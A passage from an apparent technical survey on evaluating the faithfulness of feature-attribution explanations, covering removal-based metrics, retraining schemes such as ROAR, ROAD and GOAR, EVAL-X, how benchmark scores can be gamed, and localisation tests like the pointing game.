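AOPC also depends on the network. When the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, the AOPC of its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. A higher AOPC can therefore reflect a better network, so explanation methods have to be compared on the same network.

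### Least relevant first, deletion and insertion

Evaluators can also remove the least relevant features first. With a good ranking, the output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a lower AOPC is better. Papers abbreviate the two orders as MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). Like comprehensiveness, MoRF tests whether the prediction needs the top-ranked features. LeRF removes those features last, so it tests whether they are enough to support the prediction, as sufficiency does.

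Petsiuk and colleagues introduced a popular variant in 2018, which Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) analyse in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. The deletion curve plots the model's output against the share of pixels removed, most relevant first, until none remain. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. The insertion curve plots the output as pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image, most relevant first, and a larger area is better.

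These curves are closely related to the earlier ones. In the example above, the four outputs in the heatmap's order average 0.525, which is the original 0.9 minus the AOPC of 0.375. Deletion and AOPC therefore rank methods identically on a given image when computed over the same steps. An insertion curve uses the same altered images as a complete LeRF run, in reverse order, provided both use the same replacement value.

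Hama and colleagues illustrate deletion with a photograph that a classifier confidently labels as an albatross. Ranking its pixels by Integrated Gradients gives an area under the deletion curve of 0.27. The area would be the same if the confidence stayed at 1 until 27% of the pixels were gone and then dropped to zero.

The measure needs an adjustment for models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, because their output does not end near zero when every feature has its replacement value. Hama and colleagues therefore draw a straight line from the first output to the last and measure the area between that line and the curve. If the features contribute independently, random orders have an average area of exactly zero, so the baseline does not have to be computed. Interactions between features shift that average and make it possible for some other order to score better than the one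 given by the Shapley values.

MoRF and LeRF test different claims, so they can rank methods very differently. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods, along with an edge detector that ignores the model, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the MoRF order, the best method was either gradient times input or SHAP, depending on the replacement value. In the LeRF order, gradient times input came last, and the top two were the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation.

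Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons. The first is that edge-like heatmaps give low attributions to large blocks of uniform colour, and overwriting those blocks with an average colour removes little that the classifier could use. The second is that gradient times input and SHAP produce negative attributions, and the LeRF run started with the most negative pixels instead of those closest to zero. Both methods did worse than random orders on the full test set but better than random on the 1,600 images where the model's confidence was at most 0.8. A pixel that counts strongly against the class is still relevant, so "least relevant" needs a definition before the test starts.

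The conflict also appears in other networks. Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight methods on nine combinations of dataset and network in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8, and the MoRF and LeRF rankings did not reach that level in any of the nine combinations. When only the network changed and the dataset and removal order stayed the same, rankings were strongly correlated in only 2 of 18 comparisons. When only the dataset changed, they were strongly correlated in 5 of 18. Rankings stayed nearly the same only across training stages of a single network.

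### Settings that can change the winner

"Removing" a pixel always means replacing it with something, and the choice of replacement can change which method scores highest. Tomsett and colleagues found that gradient times input had the highest MoRF score when they replaced pixels with the average colour of the dataset, but SHAP had the highest when they used random colours and changed nothing else. They point out that painting every pixel along an edge in the average colour leaves the edge visible at a different contrast, while random colours break it up.

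In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the deletion test on a much larger scale. They scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same network and varying only what replaced the deleted pixels. The replacements included noise, a single fixed value, local averages, shuffled pixels and filters that keep part of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that, in their view, a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

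A linear model shows where the problem comes from. Take $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (6, 1), where the output is 9. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 6 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, which matches the ranking from gradient times input. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by 0.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 1.5 for $x_2$. The features' original values no longer matter, and the plain gradient ranks the features correctly. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models in general, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, among others, get the best possible deletion scores when features are replaced with zero. When noise is added, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible scores. Nothing about a linear model is hidden, so knowing the model better cannot resolve this disagreement.

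An evaluator can at least avoid giving one method an obvious advantage. Integrated Gradients often starts from a black image, so a test that paints removed pixels black repeats the comparison the method used to compute its attributions. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a benchmark comparison, replaces pixels with the mean colour of the training images for this reason. The right replacement also depends on the subject. A blood sugar reading of zero would indicate a medical emergency rather than missing data, and Hama and colleagues cite a warning against using zero as the replacement.

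The share of the input that the evaluator removes can also change which method scores higher. Suppose the network's output starts at 0.9 and, over three removals, falls to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 with method A's ranking and to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 with method B's. After one removal, A has the higher AOPC, 0.2 against 0.1. After three, B does, with 0.4 against about 0.34. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% of the image because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions, while Petsiuk and colleagues removed everything. An evaluator who has no reason to stop at a particular share can report the whole curve.

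The last setting is the size of the unit removed at each step. Samek and colleagues removed blocks, while Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels because using blocks requires an assumption about the size of the relevant patterns. The difference is small on tiny images, since one CIFAR-10 pixel covers about 0.1% of the picture and one of Samek's blocks covers 0.157%. Mixing units within a comparison is riskier. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* applies pixel flipping to 70 chest X-rays, setting single pixels to zero for Grad-CAM but whole segments to zero for LIME. Ten steps remove far more of the X-ray for LIME than for Grad-CAM, so the two curves are comparable only if plotted against the area removed.

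### The objection that altered inputs are strange

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, which makes it an out-of-distribution input. If the score for "horse" falls, the model may have lost evidence for that class, or it may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar kind of picture. The grey pixels can also create evidence for another class. Hama and colleagues report that Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image rather than a grey one because an oval patch of pixels on plain grey might lead the classifier to predict "balloon".

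*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual version of this objection is too weak. For a given trained model, it says, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and removing features can violate this expectation. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To remove a word, which is the whole input, an evaluator replaces it with a special mask token that never appeared in training on the task. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for that token, which comes mainly from the model's starting weights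 and training settings. The scores measure a real property of the model, but they don't show how it learned to treat words as evidence.

Picard and colleagues measured how strange altered images become, using the distance between the network's internal representation of each altered image and that of its nearest neighbour among normal images. Deletion accumulates 80% of its area under the curve early, while the images are still fairly close to normal by this measure. Insertion accumulates 80% of its area from strange images, yet it ranked the methods more consistently across 11 replacement values. Picard and colleagues attribute this to insertion starting from a strange image, which favours the methods that bring it back to normal in the fewest steps. Insertion's stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that it measures faithfulness.

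### Filling the gaps with plausible content

One way to address the objection is to use a more natural replacement. In-painting software fills a removed region with content that fits its surroundings, so the result looks like a photograph. But this can restore the evidence that the evaluator removed. If the evaluator removes a horse's leg, good in-painting software may add another leg, and the score will not fall even if the model depended on the original leg.

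Picard and colleagues found this trade-off among all the replacements they tested. Those that removed more information also made the images stranger, and in-painting did not solve the problem. For most replacements, the network still confidently predicted some class when the entire image was replaced. The researchers propose optimising a replacement image for each network so that it leaves the network's last internal layer at zero. This improved the trade-off, but it means the test uses a different replacement for each network.

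ROAD, a method by Rong and colleagues, fills each missing pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. They reported that this brought MoRF and LeRF rankings into agreement. Duan and colleagues tried ROAD in both orders on two networks with different datasets, and found no strong correlation between any two of the four resulting rankings. This was a small check, but it included the MoRF and LeRF rankings for the same network, which ROAD was meant to bring into agreement.

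Text has an equivalent of in-painting, in which a language model proposes plausible words for the gaps and the evaluator averages the classifier's predictions over them. Hase and colleagues compared this with four simpler options: inserting the mask token, deleting the words, setting their numerical representations to zero, and blocking the network's attention to them. They removed random words and recorded the classifier's accuracy, assuming that a smaller loss of accuracy means a less strange input. The mask token and blocked attention did best. Zeroing was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token, and plausible words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Accuracy is a rough measure of strangeness, because a plausible new word can be evidence for another class, and the classifier would then be wrong about an ordinary sentence.

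### Making the model familiar with masked inputs

Hase and colleagues prefer to change how the model is trained. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. The model is then already familiar with masked inputs when the evaluation begins. This training lowered test accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. It raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the removed words then made almost no difference.

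The training also changed the explanation scores. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the sufficiency losses were as follows, in percentage points:

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Lower scores are better. Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost determine the prediction, scored better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the model trained with masked copies. Each method produced new explanations for each model, so some of the change may come from the models rather than the test. Hase and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that their training removes the influence of the starting weights. The larger limitation is that the remedy doesn't work for a model already in use, because retraining it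 with masked copies produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

F-Fidelity, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leaves the original model alone and fine-tunes a copy of it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share β. To score an explanation, the evaluator removes a random selection from its top $s$ features and checks how often the copy still gives the right label. For an input with $N$ features, the number removed is

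$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta N)$$

where α is the share of the top features that the evaluator would like to remove. The cap keeps the evaluation within the amount of damage that the copy has seen. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, one copy serves for all explanation methods.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with explanations whose order of quality they controlled. They mixed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% noise into a heatmap, assuming that more noise makes it worse. A good metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order), plain removal, which removes the top features and runs the original model, scored −0.81 for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. F-Fidelity scored 0.60 there and 1.00 on a larger image dataset. On film-review sentences, plain removal already ranked the versions correctly.

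This is good evidence that plain removal can fail badly on images and that F-Fidelity reduces the failure. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between explanation methods, because noticing that a heatmap has become noisier is easier than choosing between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The assumption about noise also holds only if the original heatmap was good. Zheng and colleagues score explanations of one model by the behaviour of its fine-tuned copy, which may have learned to rely on other features.

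For large language models, some evaluators use a softer kind of removal, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. A word with an attribution of 0.9 stays in about nine out of ten random draws. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in the resulting scores. Suppose one method gives three words attributions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 80% of them on average and the second keeps 20%. The first will score better on a sufficiency test simply because the model receives more of the text.

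Their correction raises all of a method's attributions $s_i$ to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The evaluator then repeats the test for different values of π. On two open language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, an attribution method that Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper did well when the test removed the important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them. The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the inputs more natural. Huang and Chan remove a word by setting its representation to zero, one of the replacements that did poorly in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

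### What happens when the score becomes the goal

ERASER, the text benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, let researchers compete on removal scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) asked in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* whether such competition would lead to better explanations. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. A second network inside the wrapper classifies each input as an original text, highlighted words alone, or a text with its highlighted words removed. Originals go to the classifier as usual, so their predictions and explanations don't change. The wrapper outputs 100% confidence in the predicted class for highlighted words alone and 0% for a text without them.

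Hsia and colleagues give the example of a short positive review for which the classifier has a confidence of 0.7. Without the highlighted words the confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper turns the 0.4 into 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest possible value for that review. On ERASER's film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

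| Source of the highlights | Classifier alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 in every row and both columns. With the wrapper, random highlights scored far higher than the best real method did without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when it saw just the highlighted words.

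Comprehensiveness can be defended here because it correctly describes the wrapped system, which is a different model and does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are removed. But the system behaves this way only on inputs that nobody except an evaluator would supply. The wrapper directly threatens any leaderboard that lets competitors submit their own models. It is less of a threat when one evaluator compares several methods on a model that none of their inventors controls. Even then, the scores depend on how the model treats damaged texts, which its training did not specify.

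Training on masked texts does not rule out gaming either. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, is meant to catch highlights that merely signal the model's answer. It passes the highlighted words to a separate evaluator network trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues took the predicted label and highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. These highlights contained no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, but the evaluator network still reached 83.7% accuracy from them, against the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. The drop was within the 10% that Hsia and colleagues had set as the limit for detection.

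Researchers can also optimise a removal score without changing the model, by searching for the words that maximise it. Hase and colleagues gave each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A more systematic search, which improves a set by swapping words in and out, did better still, and Hase and colleagues recommend it for models trained with masked copies. Searching this way is sensible if sufficiency is what the user wants to know. But a high sufficiency score then only confirms that the search worked, and a different test is needed to show that the explanation is faithful in any other sense.

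## Retraining the model after features are removed

Hase and colleagues made a model familiar with masked inputs before explaining it. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) leaves the explained model alone and trains a new one on data that lack the features an explanation method ranked highest. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it because a network may fail on altered images merely because they look unfamiliar. The procedure has four steps:

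1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest attributions first, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from scratch, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting, because accuracy varies between training runs.

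Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information about the class, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on images like these.

### Common methods against a random ranking

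With the top 90% of pixels removed, the new networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no pixels removed) | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
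| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than random pixel removal on every dataset, whatever share of the pixels was removed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did slightly better than random at 10% and worse from 30% on. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. On Birdsnap, the retrained model still reached 65.0% accuracy after SmoothGrad was used to remove 90% of the pixels.

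The two best-performing methods are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why either method did well, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

### What retraining gives up

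ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the network whose predictions are being explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the result is harder to interpret, because other pixels may carry the same information.

ROAR gives a poor score to a faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark. The heatmap marks the watermark, and ROAR paints it over in every photograph. The new network then learns to recognise horses by their shape, so accuracy barely falls. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing several different shares of the pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. This doesn't help here because the first network didn't use the horse's pixels, so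 a faithful heatmap need not rank them next.

The opposite can happen as well, and Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data seems to be a case of it. They generated 16 features as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and **a** is zero except in the first four features. The other twelve contain only noise. A deliberately bad ranking put those twelve on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they disappeared, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

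Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the goal is to find which features carry information about the label. But all 16 features share the noise term η, so the least-squares model they used gives weight to the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore depended on those 12 features, although a model retrained without them can cancel the noise using the four that remain.

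ROAR also doesn't score individual predictions. It gives one accuracy for each method and share of features removed, so it can't identify which heatmaps are bad. It requires a lot of computation, since testing 18 methods at five shares with five runs each means training 450 networks per dataset. Sarpong and Commey note that the computation required has confined ROAR to small-scale use, though they still rate it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

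### Evidence that survives because of its sign

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the worse-than-random results and traces part of them to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with strongly negative attributions stay in the image longest.

Such pixels can lie on the object itself. Suppose the legs in a horse photograph raise the score for "horse" from 5 to 6 and the score for "cow" from 1 to 3, while "dog" stays at 1. The probability of "horse" then falls from 96.5% to 94.6%, so an attribution of the probability gives the legs a negative value even though they raised the horse score. In cow photographs the legs support the predicted class, so ROAR removes them. Visible legs then become a sign of "horse", which the new network can learn.

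This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring alone lifted the gradient methods from below random to slightly above it, since squaring attributions ranks features in the same order as dropping their signs. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. With 10% of the pixels kept, Integrated Gradients gave the highest accuracy on all three of their small datasets. On STL-10, a set of object photographs, it reached 72.0%, against 60.2% for random pixels. Hooker and colleagues had earlier tried the same test and found little difference between the methods. Cai and colleagues say this was because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions.

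They also take Integrated Gradients ranking first as a sign that their test works, since theory led them to expect it. This is weak support. Their test fills removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour that method. Integrated Gradients was also almost indistinguishable from random on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a newer type of network.

### What the shape of the hole gives away

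Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. For example, a classifier might be trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR replaces it with a grey patch, which is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new network can predict the class from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives even a perfect explanation a very low score.

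Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps showing which pixels an explanation had selected. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

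They describe the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. An evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information the mask leaks about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image, and it offsets the second. With a uniform grey fill, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is nearly zero and offsets almost none of the leak.

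Remove and Debias (ROAD) makes it hard to detect which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little random noise. If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the pixel becomes 1.6/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.4 before the noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on one another, so ROAD solves their equations together.

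Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of fill. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Rankings compared | Uniform fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

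ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changed the rankings any more, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Without retraining, ROAD scores the same network that the attributions explain, and an evaluator can again look at single predictions. The agreement between removal orders may not carry over to other networks, since Duan and colleagues found no strong correlation in their smaller check.

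### Blurry masks and the geometry of the data

The shape of the holes still matters when they are hidden. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images, with two rankings that ignore the model. One removed random single pixels, and the other removed one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for the rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing.

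They then blurred the heatmaps of real methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a light Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets and the ROAD score in 78. Without added blur, differences in smoothness between methods accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of features removed.

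A simplified version of their proof shows how a worthless explanation can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the input is two coin tosses, the label is the first toss, and the model uses only the second. A correct explanation identifies the second toss, so ROAR removes it, and a new model predicts the label perfectly from the first. An "explanation" that always identifies the first toss, whatever the model does, scores higher because ROAR removes that toss and the new model can only guess.

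Blurring can also improve the score legitimately, though. If a noisy heatmap marks scattered pixels on a bird's head, blurring fills the gaps so that the whole head is removed, and the mask makes better use of what the heatmap already contained. But methods whose heatmaps differ in smoothness are then no longer comparable, and the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects, may partly reflect the shape of their masks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting smoothness next to the score. Comparing each method with random masks of similar smoothness would be a further safeguard.

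Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all, because the resulting score depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. The images become identical only when both pixels are removed, so ROAR gives the same result for attributions of (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the coordinates were rotated so that the whole difference lay along one axis, removing a single coordinate would make the images identical.

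GOAR shifts each image a certain distance against the direction given by its attribution, uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) to pull the result back towards realistic images, and trains new models on the results. It then counts every example that the new models have misclassified at any distance tried so far, because an image pushed far enough can become recognisable again. Without the diffusion step, the new models learned to identify the class from traces of the subtracted attribution, and every attribution method looked worse than random.

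In one test, Park and colleagues generated data with 64 features, each of which averaged 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct attribution. ROAR and ROAD scores did not differ between the versions, while GOAR gave higher scores to those with less noise. On two tabular datasets with known important features, GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.95 with the share of those features that each explanation method found. ROAR's correlations were −0.75 and −0.63, so it tended to give worse explanations higher scores.

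The tabular result makes GOAR look somewhat better than it is. The known answers came from simple models such as logistic regression, where the gradient always points along the coefficients. Shifting the input along the attribution favors methods that return a direction, as the gradient does. Consistent with this, plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored best in Park and colleagues' other experiments. They acknowledge that removing pixels is acceptable when the aim is only to rank them.

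### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the label

The choice of features can also give away the class in models like those that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, where a predictor receives only the features that a selector picks. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained one such system, L2X, to classify handwritten digits using one selected pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel cannot show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, so the selector must have identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. ROAR would not detect this, because a new model could learn the same code.

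EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator model $q$ on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature:

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

Here $m(x,r)$ is the input $x$ with the features marked by $r$ kept and the others masked, and $y$ is the true label. Because the masks are random, their shape says nothing about the class, and the evaluator has no code to learn. Its accuracy on the selected features is the score:

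| System (handwritten digits) | Own accuracy | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own system, and it trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, so a high score is unsurprising. Two radiologists who compared selections on 50 chest X-rays also ranked REAL-X first almost every time. They judged whether the selection was enough for a diagnosis, which is a test of plausibility.

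The test catches codes that mean something only to the system that made them, but it misses explanations that reveal the label through real evidence. Hsia and colleagues highlighted ten label-typical words per film review, which was enough to pass. With 100 such words, the evaluator's accuracy was 92.4%, nearly equal to the classifier's own. Someone with access to the evaluator needs only one word, found by searching the review for any word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer. To do without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator on the same data and combined their votes, which gave 91.0% with 100 words.

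*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* describes encoding explanations as those that score better than seems possible from the values they show. L2X's single pixel fits this description. Words such as "superb" in a positive review fit it less well, because they are evidence for "positive" in the data. EVAL-X correctly treats them as evidence, but it can't show whether the classifier used them because it doesn't use the classifier at all.

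### Information in the data and use by the model

Retraining suits an evaluator who wants to know which features in a dataset contain information about the label. A hospital that wants to drop some blood tests can retrain its model without them and see whether the predictions get worse. Someone who suspects a shortcut, a feature such as a watermark that predicts the label without being part of the task, can retrain on that feature alone. High accuracy would show that the shortcut is available to any model trained on the data, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires tests on that model.

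*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces an attribution method and reports that removing half the pixels by its ranking lowered ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, below the result for any competing method. The paper concludes that its method is the most accurate at finding the features essential to the model's decisions. The result supports a narrower claim, that the removed pixels held much of the information a new model would need. The smoothness of the masks may also have contributed to the low accuracy.

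As a compromise, Cai and colleagues suggest retraining only the last layer of the explained network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The network can't learn to detect new patterns, so the horse classifier could not switch to horse shapes unless its earlier layers already responded to them. But the new last layer may weigh the patterns those layers detect differently from the old one.

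Accuracy after retraining does not explain why the original model rejected a particular loan applicant. If a lender retrains its model without credit utilisation and accuracy stays the same, other features can replace utilisation across the dataset. The original model may still have rejected the applicant because of their utilisation.

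## Testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

An evaluator who knows which features a model uses can check every explanation against them, without removing anything from the input or retraining the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data (the features that determine the label) from ground truth about the model (the features that influence its prediction). Only ground truth about the model can show whether an explanation is faithful, but it is much harder to get, so most benchmarks start from the data and rely on an argument that the model uses the same features. That argument is weakest when the ground truth is a box someone drew on a photograph, and strongest when a researcher wrote the model's rule by hand.

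### Boxes around objects

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. The evaluator names a class that appears in the photograph, such as "dog", and finds the highest point of the heatmap for that class. A point on a dog is a hit, and any other point is a miss:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\mathrm{hits}}{\#\mathrm{hits} + \#\mathrm{misses}}$$

The final score averages this accuracy over the classes. The paper widened every object's outline by 15 pixels so that coarse heatmaps could compete with fine ones.

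Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, this strategy scored 69.5%, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one of the networks. The paper therefore added a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on this subset, and the best method, a version of the paper's own Excitation Backprop, scored 72.3%.

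Overlap scores use the whole heatmap. The evaluator keeps the pixels above some threshold as a region $H$ and compares them with the box $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H \cup B|}$$

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object to overlap scores because a correct heatmap can score low. If a model recognises a dog by its head, which covers 200 of the 1,000 pixels in the box around the dog, a perfect heatmap scores only 0.2.

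The more serious problem, as the horse and the watermark illustrated, is that a box around the dog is the right answer only if the model used the dog. The 2016 paper lists as a failure a heatmap for "sink" that highlighted the tap, and explains that sinks and taps often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the heatmap was correct and should not have been scored against a box around the sink.

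An evaluator can find out by changing the dog and its surroundings separately. Suppose two models give these probabilities of "dog":

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn (the original) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same dog on a beach | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| The lawn without the dog | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The box is a fair target for model A, which depends on the dog, but a faithful heatmap for model B would fail the pointing game because B depends mostly on the lawn. Arras and colleagues cite real models like B, including image classifiers that missed a cow on a beach and identified a "herd of sheep" in an empty, hilly landscape. The edited photographs have to look natural, or the model may be reacting to the editing. If they do, an evaluator can restrict a localisation score to the images that pass the check.

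### Mosaics of several photographs

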